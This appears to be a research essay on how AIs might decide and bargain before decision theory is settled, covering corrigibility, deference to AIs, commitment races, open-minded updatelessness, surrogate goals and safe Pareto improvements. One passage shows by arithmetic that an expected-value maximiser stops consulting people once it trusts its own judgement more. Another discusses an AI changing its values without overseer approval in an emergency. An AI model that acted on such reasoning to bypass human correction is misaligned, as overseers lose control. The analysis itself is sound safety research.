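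This system never has to finish reflecting, because people can do that themselves once the task has given them time. The rule therefore assumes that a suitable task exists. Stopping everyone else from building a dangerous AI seems to require a lot of thought about what other people will do, and some of them may be predicting what the system will do, so the limits could rule out thinking that the task needs.

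### Philosophy before anything else

In the seed-AI discussion, Dai wrote that it seems dangerous to put a superhuman amount of computation into anything except philosophy. Any decision theory that people devise may have a flaw that others can exploit, so he would rather use the computation to find and fix such flaws than to run one particular theory. His rule would apply until the philosophical computation led to the conclusion that it was time to do something else.

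The AI is allowed to study decision theory and how philosophy makes progress, but not to plan, trade or invent at a superhuman level. The computers it runs on still need electricity, repairs and protection from thieves, so somebody has to make everyday decisions at a human level, using some ordinary decision rule.

Dai's practice may suggest an interim decision procedure. *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried* is a discussion of investments in Anthropic. In it, a participant who appears to be Dai writes that he is very confused about how to apply FDT and its relatives in practice, and that he relies mostly on a mixture of other views, including common-sense ethics and standard game theory based on CDT. This seems reasonable for a person, whom few others can predict accurately, but it would suit an AI less well if strangers could predict its choices by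 running copies of it.

The rule assumes that an AI can become good at philosophy before it is good at anything else. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog thinks it reasonably likely that people can get AIs to do good philosophy, with the greatest difficulty being that the answers generally can't be verified. Dai himself regards an AI that does bad philosophy as a serious risk. He worries less that it would choose CDT than that it would make a subtler mistake, such as simulating another agent for too long and giving that agent a reason to commit to a greedy demand. Since philosophy can itself be risky, builders who adopted the rule might have to let the AI study bargaining in general but forbid it to model any particular rival.

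### Leaving disputed acts to people

The participant in that discussion who compared decision theory to values also suggested that builders might make AIs "decision-theoretically corrigible". Such an AI would try to avoid actions that rely on a decision theory people might reject on reflection, and would help people sort out their problems with decision theory. The participant had no opinion on whether this approach was more promising for decision theory than for values.

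The suggestion extends the older idea of corrigibility. The essay *Corrigibility* uses the word broadly, for AI systems that help their users find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, clarify their preferences and stay in effective control.

A decision-theoretically corrigible AI can act freely when all plausible theories agree, but disputed cases are harder. When Omega asks for $100, paying relies on an updateless theory and refusing relies on CDT or EDT, and people might reject any of these. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes relies on CDT and taking one relies on some rival theory. Taking neither box would avoid taking sides, but it is wrong according to every theory. The rule must also specify a default act, and no default is neutral between the theories.

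The AI could ask people what to do, provided that Omega is willing to wait for their answer. Whether it asks may itself depend on how it makes decisions. Suppose an AI thinks a plan is 60% likely to be what people want. The plan is worth 10 if so and −10 if not. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If people always know the right answer, the AI can ask them, act only when it should, and expect 0.6 × 10 = 6. But if they give the right answer only with probability r, asking is worth

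0.6 × r × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − r) × 10 = 10r − 4,

which is more than 2 only if r is above 60%. With equal stakes on both sides, an AI that maximises expected value stops asking once it trusts its own judgement more than people's. After long reflection on decision theory it might well do so. Builders who want it to go on asking would have to make this part of the rule, since uncertainty alone won't guarantee it.

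### The first AIs that people rely on

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses a broader kind of deferral, in which people hand AIs virtually all the work of developing safer successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. Redwood favours handing over to AIs only slightly more capable than the work requires. These AIs would stay corrigible to some group of people, who would keep control of long-run questions of value such as how to govern the Earth. The AIs would then make their successors better aligned and wiser. Redwood calls the range of good enough starting points a "Basin of Good Deference". It is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but not that it is easy to reach.

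The plan shares features with the restrictions above, such as low capability and human correction, but it doesn't solve the decision-theoretic problem. Redwood thinks judgement as good as that of top human experts is probably enough, partly because evidence can clear up many disagreements between experts. But evidence has done little to settle the disagreement between CDT and EDT. These AIs might also gain time by coordinating with foreign adversaries or sabotaging them, in which case they would be bargaining, and perhaps answering threats, from the start.

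Developers already sell models with some disposition towards questions of decision theory. Training can change that disposition, as it did when Kimi moved towards CDT in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*. A developer who wanted a more cautious default could train an AI to behave conventionally when in doubt. For example, an AI that kept its promises as decent people do would pay the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker without consulting any theory.

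Conventional behaviour doesn't solve the problem either, because people have no settled customs for dealing with copies of themselves. Training against odd answers may also do lasting harm. In a discussion about handing important questions to AIs, Forethought considers how selecting against moral reasoning that looks weird to people could lock in something mediocre. Decision theory seems to face the same danger, since many people find it absurd to pay Omega. If trainers penalised an AI for saying it would pay, it might never fairly examine the argument for paying.

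### Waiting is also a policy

The central objection to these restrictions is that doing less isn't neutral when others can predict what the AI will do. They respond to its present disposition whether or not anyone intended that disposition as a commitment. If they can verify that the AI's code won't change before December, then it is committed until December, like the driver without a steering wheel.

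Suppose an AI postpones every binding agreement until it has finished reflecting, and everyone knows this. A builder could spend 40 on a cooling plant that fits only the AI's machines and would save the AI 100. The two could agree on a price of 70, payable out of the savings, and each would gain 30. But since nobody else could use the plant, the AI could offer a price of 1 once it was built. The builder therefore wants a binding promise first. The AI won't give one, so the builder doesn't build the plant.

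A rival may treat the AI worse because it knows that the AI will not bind itself this year. If the two will share a gain of 10, for example, the rival may visibly commit to taking 8. The AI then gets 2, instead of the 5 it might have secured by committing first.

Threats are one case where the details of the restriction matter. In an example from Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, Stormy stands to gain by blackmailing Donald because she knows he would rather pay her than have his indiscretion exposed.

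An AI that postpones only binding agreements is in Donald's position. Handing over money isn't a binding agreement, so the AI can pay at once, which makes it worth blackmailing. If the builders also froze all payments made under pressure, the AI would let the blackmailer's deadline pass. A blackmailer who understood this would have no reason to make the threat, but the AI would still be exposed to people who carry out their threats regardless.

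Builders therefore have to choose what the AI does when a deadline arrives before it has an answer. That choice favours some theories over others. An updateless agent might respond to blackmail by letting the deadline pass, while CDT recommends paying once the threat has arrived. An instruction to "wait" doesn't specify which of these the AI should do.

### How many predictors the AI meets

A defender of restriction can reply that this harm may be small. It depends on how many capable predictors the AI deals with before it finishes reflecting, and an AI that meets none loses nothing strategically by waiting.

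Suppose a waiting AI loses 3 each time it meets such a predictor, as in the division of 10 above. Suppose also that an AI that commits early avoids these losses, but has a 10% chance of binding itself to something that loses it 500. Committing early then has an expected loss of 50, while waiting loses 3 × m × T if the interim lasts T months and the AI has m such meetings a month.

| Length of the interim | Meetings a month at which waiting costs as much as committing |
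|---|---|
| 1 month | 16.7 |
| 1 year | 1.4 |
| 10 years | 0.14, or one every seven months |

Restricting the AI is much easier to justify if the interim is short or the AI is isolated. If a mistaken commitment would lose 50,000 instead of 500, each figure in the right-hand column rises a hundredfold. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the AI would have to use its interim rule to estimate them, but builders can still reduce the losses from waiting by keeping the AI away from other powerful agents.

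They may find this difficult. A predictor starts to matter at an accuracy barely above chance in Newcomb's problem and at about 83% in the first threat example. Anyone who can run a copy of the AI, or question it thousands of times, may be able to predict it more accurately than that. A company that sells access to its AI gives every customer some opportunity to study it.

Counting the AI's meetings with predictors may also miss some of them. A predictor who obtains the AI's code during the interim can use it years later, after the restriction has ended. By then the AI can't cause a different prediction, and if it is a CDT agent, it won't care that its choice is evidence about the prediction. To keep losses small, builders would therefore have to protect the AI's code and the records of its reasoning, as well as delay its negotiations.

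### The cost of delay

People also lose whatever the AI could have done for them in the meantime, such as medical research. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that some waste is tolerable because the resources available to humanity in the long run are astronomically large. This is less reassuring to someone who thinks that creating twice as many happy people is twice as good, because they will count losing 1% of those resources as losing 1% of everything that matters.

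Competition may set a much shorter limit. Yudkowsky's task system has about three months before a more dangerous AI arrives. Redwood Research tentatively estimates that AIs that start well have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a little lead time, such as one month. It also thinks such AIs might run more than 30 times as fast as people. At 30 times human speed, each copy would do two and a half years of thinking in one month, and seven and a half years in three. But Redwood's estimate is about managing risks, and it doesn't imply that the AIs could settle decision theory in that time.

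Dai is much less optimistic about what people can do quickly, and writes in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that at least one of the AI risks other than takeover probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades. One copy of an AI running at 30 times human speed could do thirty years of human thinking in a year, but that would close the gap only if the AI's philosophy is as good as people's and more hours of thought are what the subject needs. If the difficulty is that nobody can check the answers, thinking faster may only produce a wrong answer sooner.

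An AI that acts only on reasoning its human overseers can follow may also have to compete with AIs that use everything they understand. Redwood thinks human labour could quickly become uncompetitive once AIs do most of the work, so a rule that sends disputed decisions back to people costs more as the number of such decisions rises. This pressure would tempt builders to declare the reflection finished.

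### Deciding that reflection is finished

If the AI decides when the interim ends, it does so using the decision procedure it may be about to replace. A CDT agent that expects to lose money if it accepts a defence of EDT has a reason to end its reflection early. Dai's rule avoids this bias by leaving the decision to a process of philosophical inquiry, but the AI might still misjudge when the inquiry is complete.

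People could decide instead, but they might be judging work beyond their own ability. Forethought asks whether anyone could tell that an AI had become superhuman at philosophy. Its interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, also doubts that having AIs repeatedly evaluate themselves would work well enough.

Builders could avoid such judgements by fixing a date, but if the date were public, others could plan around it. A blackmailer who expected the AI to start refusing to give in to threats in January would make the threat in December.

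Builders might instead test for stability, ending the interim period once no new argument had changed the AI's verdict for the equivalent of ten years of thought. An AI could pass this test by reading only arguments it already accepted. Checking whether several AIs with different starting principles reach the same verdict would be a better test, but they might agree because they had learned from the same texts.

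Perhaps nobody needs to declare the whole subject finished. In the discussion under *Wei Dai's Shortform*, one participant objected to saying that fields like these need a full solution, but also to saying that nothing in them has a deadline, because people sometimes need a particular piece of progress before a particular situation arrives. Another agreed that the important question is whether people understand enough to allow some particular action, but thought it might never be fine to build an AI more capable than humans.

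On this approach, builders would lift the restrictions one kind of act at a time. They might let the AI sign a one-year supply contract long before they let it rewrite its own code. They could adapt a standard from Redwood's discussion, in which people would hand over to AIs once their best guess is that doing so is better than the alternatives, even though handing over at that point might be extremely risky if time were running out. By that standard, builders would lift a restriction once it seemed likely to do more harm than it prevented.

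Applying this standard requires estimating the harm a restriction does, and that estimate depends on the decision theory used. Suppose a predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and the AI is not yet allowed to take only that box. The restriction is a gain of $1,000 under CDT if the AI takes both boxes instead, but a large loss under EDT.

### What counts as irreversible

Many people would accept a simpler rule, that the AI may do anything it can later undo. Bostrom worried that the AI might do something irreversible while searching for a decision theory. An act is irreversible, on a natural definition, if no later act could restore the options that were open before it.

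Taken literally, the definition covers every act, because every act uses time and energy that nobody can recover. The AI's builders would have to say which options matter, and by how much. They would also have to include omissions. If the AI lets the builder of the cooling plant take another job, it loses the option of hiring that builder, just as it would by signing a contract that ruled it out.

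Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) can disagree about whether an act is reversible. Suppose 10,000 copies of an AI each manage one building and are deciding whether to draw extra power for an hour. One building makes no noticeable difference to the grid, and its copy can stop drawing at any time. If all 10,000 draw extra power, the main transformer burns out. A CDT copy considers only the effects of its own choice, which are trivial whatever the others do, so it classes the act as reversible. An EDT copy treats its own decision to draw power as evidence that the others will too, so it classes the act as likely to destroy the transformer.

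Newcomb's problem gives a similar result. On a causal view, opening both boxes has no effect on the prediction. Under FDT, the AI's choice also determines what the predictor found when it worked out that choice, and no later act can change what the predictor put in the box.

Builders could still forbid a list of acts without defining the word. The list might include rewriting the AI's own code, releasing copies of it, publishing its reasoning, destroying scarce equipment and signing a contract it can't leave. People can check such a list without agreeing on a decision theory, and it would prevent many of the mistakes Bostrom feared. It would also prevent the AI from promising to pay for the cooling plant, so builders who wanted the plant would have to permit some kinds of binding promise before the reflection ended.

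## Commitments that can be revised or are safe to make early

Builders could let an AI make some binding commitments before it finishes reflecting on decision theory. They could allow commitments that seem likely to turn out well whatever the AI later concludes, and commitments that it may revise when it thinks of something it had missed. A revisable commitment needs a rule about which discoveries justify a change, because a commitment that the AI can drop whenever it likes won't influence anybody.

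### Alice and the crazy predictor

Awareness growth happens when an agent discovers a possibility it had never considered, as opposed to one whose probability it had misjudged. For example, a board-game player might discover halfway through a game a rule they had never heard of, and so had given no probability. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), ask what an updateless agent should do when its awareness grows after it has settled on a policy. Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor.

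The predictor moves first, and Alice sees its move before choosing hers. But the predictor has already worked out how she would respond to each move, and it picks the one that suits it best. Alice scores 0 if she goes straight ("dares") and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare and crash. The predictor dares if she would swerve in response, but swerves if she would dare whatever it does. An updateless Alice therefore adopts the policy of always daring, which scores 0 rather than −1.

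Another kind of predictor, which Macé and colleagues call "crazy", dares regardless of Alice's policy. It may have odd preferences or have predicted her wrongly. In a more realistic negotiation, it could be an agent that long ago committed to an idea of fairness that Alice has never considered. Let p(C) be the probability that the predictor is crazy.

| Alice's policy | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Average |
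|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10p(C) |
| Swerve if the predictor dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Alice does better to swerve when dared if p(C) is above 1/10.

Now suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She decides always to dare and is certain that the predictor will swerve, but it dares. She realizes only afterward that the predictor may be crazy.

### What Alice can do with the new possibility

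A closed-minded agent ignores awareness growth and keeps to its plan. If Alice is closed-minded, she dares, and she crashes if the predictor is crazy. The advantage is that nobody can change the agent's policy by telling it something new. However, it isn't always clear what the policy requires, because the agent may discover that an action in its plan is impossible.

An open-minded agent asks what starting probabilities it should have had if it had known about the new possibility. It then follows the policy that would have been best given those starting probabilities, among the policies consistent with what it has already done. Ordinary updating can't do this, because Alice began by giving all of her probability to the possibilities she knew about, and updating on evidence never moves any of it to a possibility outside that list. She has to write a new list and assign new starting probabilities.

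If Alice thinks she should have treated the two kinds of predictor as equally likely, always daring scores −5 on average and swerving when dared scores −1, so she swerves. If she thinks she should have given crazy predictors only a 5% probability, always daring scores −0.5, so she dares even though she sees the predictor daring. An agent that only reacted to what it saw would swerve in both cases. Open-mindedness therefore preserves Alice's power to deter normal predictors as long as she thinks crazy ones were unlikely from the start.

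A normal predictor can exploit an open-minded Alice who would settle on equal odds. It knows that if it dares, she will think of crazy predictors for the first time and swerve. So it dares, and she scores −1, where a closed-minded Alice would have scored 0. Macé and colleagues define another kind of open-minded agent that prevents this. It revises its policy as before, unless the revision would let others exploit it by making it aware of new possibilities. In this game, that agent keeps its original policy and always dares, which scores −5 on average at equal odds.

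When a predictor dares, Alice can't tell whether it is normal or crazy. If she swerves when dared, normal predictors will dare, and if she doesn't, she will crash into crazy ones. Macé and colleagues prefer the agent that does best by its revised starting probabilities, even though others can sometimes exploit it. If Alice had known about both kinds of predictor from the beginning and thought them equally likely, she would also have chosen to swerve, losing 1 against normal predictors to save 9 against crazy ones.

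This seems right if her revised probabilities are right, but Macé and colleagues leave open how to set them. One popular idea, reverse Bayesianism, is to keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities. Suppose an AI thought a partner three times as likely to propose an equal split as to demand 60%. If it then thinks of a third demand, the first two should stay at three to one. Some philosophers object that becoming aware of a new possibility can be evidence about the relative probabilities of the old ones. The AI may think of the third demand because it has discovered a principle of fairness that favours unequal splits, and three to one may then be far too high.

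A commenter suggested that Alice could instead reserve some probability from the start for being wrong in a way she hadn't thought of. The authors agreed that she should and that this might prevent some bad commitments, but she would still have to decide what to do once a specific possibility occurred to her.

An open-minded agent may also come to want to be closed-minded. Macé and colleagues think this could happen if open-mindedness took more computing power, if the agent feared ending up with beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or if others treated closed-minded agents better. For instance, rivals might find a closed-minded agent's policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. This recreates the commitment race, because an AI in that position has a reason to stop considering new possibilities before its rivals do.

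### Letting the AI revise its standards

A discovery might justify changing a commitment even if it doesn't reveal a new possibility. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice fears a damaging fight with Bob and binds herself to accept any offer above 20%. She hasn't yet heard of Yudkowsky's method for dividing a sum, in which a player accepts greedy demands just rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by making them. If she had known of this method, she would have preferred it and had more bargaining power.

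Macé and colleagues' definition would let her switch, because she has become aware of a new option. They also want agents to be able to reconsider commitments after finding better principles for setting starting probabilities. DiGiovanni goes further and would allow any refinement that a "maximally wise" version of the agent would endorse. He calls this "really open-minded updatelessness" and credits Jesse Clifton with the idea.

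The AI has to define "maximally wise", and its definition can accidentally lock in a view that it later rejects. In DiGiovanni's example, that view is Bayesianism, which holds that rational beliefs are probabilities revised from a starting point as evidence arrives. The AI must still do what an ideal Bayesian would have wanted, even after it has stopped thinking in terms of starting probabilities.

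The AI could avoid this by leaving wisdom loosely defined. But other agents would then struggle to work out what the AI had promised, and the AI could more easily persuade itself that a wiser self would have wanted whatever is now convenient. DiGiovanni asks what minimal definition would be good enough to lock in. He warns that an AI under competitive pressure, or one that is avoiding dangerous information, may commit itself before it has found such a definition.

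### Kokotajlo's objection

Kokotajlo doubted that commitment races would end if agents rebuilt their starting probabilities. To rebuild them, an agent has to set aside what it has learned by observation and keep what it has learned by reasoning. But an agent can discover a rival's commitment by reasoning alone, so the problem recurs. He also doubted that evidence from observation and evidence from reasoning are distinct.

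The paper illustrates the difficulty with a version of Counterfactual Mugging in which Omega uses a mathematical statement instead of a coin. Suppose an AI first hears of the statement at the same moment it learns a proof of it. An open-minded AI would act on the probability it should have given the statement before seeing the proof, but nobody knows how to set such probabilities. The paper accepts that this is a problem, but replies that it affects every decision theory that relies on starting probabilities for mathematical statements. That reply defends open-mindedness against its rivals, but builders who install it as an interim rule would still need a way to set those probabilities.

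Kokotajlo also pointed out that rivals can influence what an AI becomes aware of. A rival that knows the AI is open-minded can threaten it, expecting the threat to make the AI think of such threats, revise its starting probabilities and give in. The authors replied that the AI would give in only if it would have chosen to do so with full awareness from the beginning, so rivals gain only by making it aware of things it would have wanted to know. They also think open-mindedness helps AIs that might otherwise commit early for fear of learning too much, because it lets them keep discovering possibilities without losing the advantages of being updateless.

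The reply depends on how the AI assigns probabilities to things it has just thought of. Suppose Alice gives 5% to each new kind of crazy predictor. With one new kind she still drives straight, but three bring the total to 15% and make her swerve, so a rival could profit by inventing more kinds. She could protect herself by capping the total at 5%, but then she would crash more often if crazy predictors turned out to be common. Kokotajlo allowed that a rival may find it harder to change an agent's starting probabilities than its current beliefs, but he wanted to see in more detail how much of the problem this solves.

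Soto (2024) is more pessimistic in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. He argues that a fully satisfactory way of being updateless probably doesn't exist, that superintelligent AIs won't automatically adopt one, and that bargaining might not improve much if they did. In his view, open-minded agents still face a tradeoff between the benefits of learning and the strategic benefits of not learning. He sees open-mindedness as a way to look for partial commitments that do more good than harm.

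### Learning which starting beliefs are right

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) gives a different reason for open-mindedness in updateless decision theory (UDT), which is that a strictly updateless agent may never learn. In his version of Counterfactual Mugging, Omega asks for another $100 every week, always based on the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which it predicted that the agent would pay.

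By the agent's original beliefs, each week's payment is worth $4,950 on average, as in the original case, so it pays forever. After a hundred weeks it has paid $10,000 because of a coin it knows landed tails. Some people who would happily pay once will start to feel foolish, and more so if Omega uses a digit of pi, which could never have been different.

Broad starting beliefs make the problem worse. Demski imagines an agent that initially thinks it equally likely to end up on Earth or in a world run by lizards. The lizards will reward it if its policy on Earth is to act on what it has learned, as an ordinary agent would. If the reward is worth more than $4,950, an updateless agent on Earth refuses to pay Omega, even though it now knows it will never meet the lizards. An AI needs broad starting beliefs to learn what kind of world it is in, but such beliefs are likely to include many worlds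 like the lizards' world.

An agent could avoid this by using its beliefs from an earlier date and letting that date move forward. With a one-year delay, it would pay Omega on the same coin for a year and then stop. It would also pay whenever Omega tossed a new coin, because its beliefs from a year ago don't include how that coin landed. Demski uses a similar rule to show what strict updatelessness lacks, but doesn't claim that every rational agent must follow it. An AI that used a one-year delay as its interim rule would be vulnerable to a blackmailer who could keep a threat standing for longer than that. The AI might pay, since by then the beliefs it uses would include the threat.

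Demski's main argument concerns builders who have worked out exactly what people value and want to give those values to an updateless AI. They still have to choose the AI's starting beliefs. Very broad beliefs would bring in the lizards, so the builders would like to use people's own beliefs, but nobody can write those down. Suppose they narrow the choice to two candidates and give each a 50% chance of being right. Relying on one of them even half the time would lead to catastrophe, and the AI is clever enough to work out which one that is. The builders would want the AI to do so and then use the other, rather than stay updateless about the question.

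Demski says that people, like this AI, are still working out which starting beliefs they endorse. He therefore thinks an agent should learn which starting beliefs are right, even if it keeps ignoring how Omega's coin landed. He doesn't claim to know exactly which information an agent should learn from and which it should ignore. The distinction could be especially hard to make in bargaining, because when the predictor dares, Alice gets both evidence about this predictor and a reason to rethink her starting probabilities.

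### Commitments with a waiting period

Builders and governments could change how agents make commitments, instead of changing how an AI judges its own. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Verifying a commitment takes time, so each AI may lock in its demand before it sees that the other has done the same.

The boomerang protocol adds a delay before any commitment binds. In Chicken, a driver who throws out the steering wheel gets one chance to catch it when it flies back. Agents publish their commitments through a shared system, which could be an international body or a network like Ethereum, a public record kept by many computers. The system records when each commitment was published. The rules are roughly these:

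1. Every commitment stays provisional for a fixed time and then becomes binding, unless its maker withdraws it.
2. Before the deadline, the maker submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it, and opens the seal afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment.
3. The decision may depend on what another agent decides about its own commitment, but only if that other commitment has an earlier deadline.
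4. An agent with a later deadline can let an agent with an earlier one make its decision depend on theirs. The agent with the earlier deadline may decline.

In the protocol's own example, Alice and Bob play Chicken with a waiting period of one minute. If one driver dares and the other swerves, the one who dares scores 10 and the one who swerves scores −20. Each scores −100 if they crash. At one second past the hour, Alice commits to daring. A second later, Bob commits to daring too, not having seen her commitment. Normally they would crash. Under the protocol, Alice seals a decision to keep her commitment, and Bob seals a decision to withdraw his if she keeps hers. When they open the seals, she dares and he swerves.

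The fourth rule lets them do better. Before Alice's deadline, Bob offers to stop his car, declare that she is the braver driver and pay her 1 if she stops too. He would score −1 instead of −20, and she would score 11 instead of 10. She withdraws her commitment on the condition that he keeps to his offer, and both stop.

The protocol is meant to leave only one race, at the very beginning, but it creates or leaves room for several:

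- Agents race to publish. In the example, being first is worth 30 points before any side deal, so an AI still has a reason to commit before it has thought carefully. It can use the waiting period to think again, but if it withdraws, it loses its place.
- Agents may race to seal their decisions, because a driver who seals at once is probably not going to withdraw. The protocol could require them to wait before sealing.
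- Alice can keep rejecting Bob's offers until just before the deadline in the hope of a better one. Late bargaining of this kind can fail by accident, so the protocol may need an earlier cut-off for offers.
- An agent could announce its decision and pay a trusted go-between to seal it and keep the seal secret. Others would then believe the announcement before the deadline, and agents would again gain by announcing first. The protocol has no firm answer to this.

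Bob doesn't have to yield, either. He could dare unconditionally, hoping that Alice backs down, and a reputation for doing so might help him in later games. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes a similar weakness in any promise to back down when demands clash, because an agent known to back down gives others a reason to demand more.

Agents would also have to agree to use the shared system and to make commitments elsewhere harder to make or less credible. They might agree most easily before anyone knows who will have the advantage, since an agent that can already commit ruthlessly has little reason to accept a delay. The protocol doesn't help AIs that bargain by predicting each other without communicating, because they never publish anything to which a waiting period could apply.

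### Surrogate goals

Some commitments might be safe to make early because they reduce the damage of a conflict without changing who wins it. For example, the AI could adopt a surrogate goal, an extra goal that nobody else cares about, so that a threatener can target it instead of something that matters.

In the invented example below, an AI adopts the goal that nobody should smash a certain painted stone. The AI loses 10 if it pays a threatener. If the threatener carries out an ordinary threat, the AI loses 50 and the threatener loses 5. If the threatener smashes the stone, the threatener loses 4 and the AI loses nothing, because the table scores the AI by its original goals.

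| | Ordinary threat: AI, threatener | Threat to the stone: AI, threatener |
|---|---|---|
| AI pays | −10, +10 | −10, +10 |
| AI refuses, threat carried out | −50, −5 | 0, −4 |
| Average if the AI pays 80% of the time | −18, +7 | −8, +7.2 |

Both sides do better on average with the stone. The threatener prefers to threaten the stone because smashing it is slightly easier, and the AI avoids the worst outcome. The AI can keep giving in to threats, and neither side has to change its demands by more than a small amount.

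The arrangement works only if the AI takes the threat to the stone as seriously as the ordinary threat. If it reasons that the stone doesn't really matter and gives in just 10% of the time, the threatener expects to lose 2.6 by threatening the stone and goes back to ordinary threats. The AI doesn't strictly need a new goal for this, since according to the Center on Long-Term Risk it is enough for the AI to be as likely to give in to the harmless threat as to a harmful one that would serve the threatener equally well.

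### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are an example of what Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2022) called safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off, and it is "safe" if this holds however the parties would otherwise have bargained. In the table, the stone leaves both sides at least as well off whether the AI would have paid always, sometimes or never, so nobody has to predict which it would have done.

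In Oesterheld and Conitzer's setting, people send representatives to play a game without knowing how they will play it. The people can agree to have the representatives play a different game, chosen so that everyone does at least as well as in the original however the representatives play, given some mild assumptions about their play. Builders of a bargaining AI could be in this position, since they may not know what its interim rule will lead it to demand.

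Another kind of safe Pareto improvement uses renegotiation. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two agents negotiating over the values of a successor they will build together. One demands 50% of the influence and the other demands 80%. They can't agree, and the second sets off a doomsday device. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but when these clash, each checks whether the other would accept something less terrible, and they settle on a struggle for control without doomsday devices. Both prefer this to the original outcome.

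Renegotiation can help even when the two sides disagree about what is fair. In the earlier example, AI 1 demanded 6.67 out of 10 and AI 2 demanded 5, so they got nothing. In 2024, DiGiovanni and co-authors worked out a form of renegotiation that, under certain conditions, leaves each agent at least as well off as if it had conceded completely. If AI 1 conceded, it would get the 5 that AI 2 didn't demand, and if AI 2 conceded, it would get the 3.33 that AI 1 didn't demand. Under those conditions, then, renegotiation would get them at least 8.33 of the 10 between them, so they would lose at most 1.67.

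The AIs could try for a division that wastes nothing, but they would probably disagree about which one. Limiting each AI to what it would get by conceding helps them choose the same division. It also gives AI 1 no reward for bullying, because in renegotiation AI 2 never offers AI 1 more than AI 1 would have got by accepting AI 2's demand.

### What they presuppose

The safety of these commitments depends on demands staying the same, but an agent may demand more if it expects renegotiation when demands conflict. Suppose AI 1 thinks AI 2 is equally likely to demand 3.33 or 5. Without renegotiation, AI 1 gets 5 for certain if it demands 5. If it demands 6.67, it gets 6.67 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 3.33 on average, so it demands 5. With renegotiation, demanding 6.67 gives it 6.67 half the time and 5 otherwise, or 5.83 on average, so it demands 6.67. An AI 2 that demands 5 then gets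 3.33 instead of the 5 it would have got without renegotiation, so it would rather not take part in renegotiation.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda considers two conditions that AI 2 might set before joining. Under participation independence, AI 1 makes the same demand whether or not AI 2 takes part. Under foreknowledge independence, AI 1's demand also can't depend on whether it expected AI 2 to take part. If AI 1 demanded 6.67 from everyone because it expected them all to renegotiate, it would meet the first condition but not the second. Nobody yet knows whether the stricter condition is necessary.

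The stricter condition could determine when an AI should adopt a surrogate goal. An AI that already cares about the stone when it chooses its demands has a reason to avoid provoking threats. It has less reason to be moderate if it chooses its demands first, knowing that later threats will target only the stone. Surrogate goals may therefore work only if the AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment, and possibly before it has finished reflecting on decision theory.

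An AI that wants to keep its old demands also has to know what they would have been. DiGiovanni's instruction is roughly to bargain as one would have if the other side had been unwilling to make the improvement, but without the conflict. He asks how an agent could define "would have" precisely. An AI whose code always renegotiates would have to reason about what that code would do if it didn't renegotiate, and decision theorists have no settled account of such reasoning. Two AIs may reach different answers about the same agent. If one AI can't tell from the other's code whether the other is sincere, it may wrongly refuse to take part, or fail to give the other a reason to take part.

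Even if agents agree on a baseline, they may not adopt the improvement. Oesterheld points out that showing an improvement is better than the default doesn't explain why agents should choose it over every other alternative to the default. An agent that doesn't adopt the improvement may also bargain more aggressively against agents known to have adopted it. An AI's leanings in decision theory could affect whether it sees a reason to adopt the improvement, and the agenda raises the possibility that early AIs' attitudes will shape what later AIs do.

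The Center thinks that AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that they or their developers will rule out this option by mistake. Developers might, for example, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval as a precaution. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center thinks developers could keep the option open, with little added risk, by letting the AI adopt a surrogate goal when it can't reach its overseers.

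The agenda includes plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, and to write a simple list of warning signs for AIs and developers. The Center reports from informal experience that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even when given a lot of background material. It also warns that training models to keep their options open could make them delay the commitments that these improvements require.

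### When uncertainty is a reason to commit now

Most arguments for delay depend on an AI or a government choosing better once it knows more. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes agreements that waiting can make impossible, because both sides want them only while they are uncertain. For example, a homeowner and an insurer can make a deal that benefits both before lightning strikes the house, but not after.

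Forethought's main example is a deal between the United States and China to share future resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of nearly everything. The winner will have 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each side values every tenfold increase equally, so 10,000 units are worth 4, 100 are worth 2 and 1 is worth 0. If each has a 50% chance of winning, the contest is worth 2 to each on average, the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer a guaranteed 5,000.

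They need only 200 of the 10,000 units to make both sides as well off as they would be in the contest, which leaves a surplus of 9,800. The surplus shrinks as the likely winner becomes clearer:

| Chance that the stronger side wins | Surplus from a deal, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 37% |
| 99% | 9% |

If the two sides start at even odds and then learn that one of them is 90% likely to win, the surplus falls from 98% to 60% whichever side is ahead. Forethought shows that if both sides have the same beliefs and update them correctly, they should never expect waiting to increase the surplus. The weaker side can give up enough of the larger surplus available now to persuade the stronger side not to wait.

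This depends on the two sides agreeing about the odds. If each thinks it is 95% likely to win, each wants at least 6,310 units, but there are only 10,000 to share. In this example, no deal is possible if both put their own chances above about 92.5%. Even so, the example gives an AI a reason not to postpone every agreement until it has finished reflecting. By then it may know who will win, and the winner will have little reason to share.

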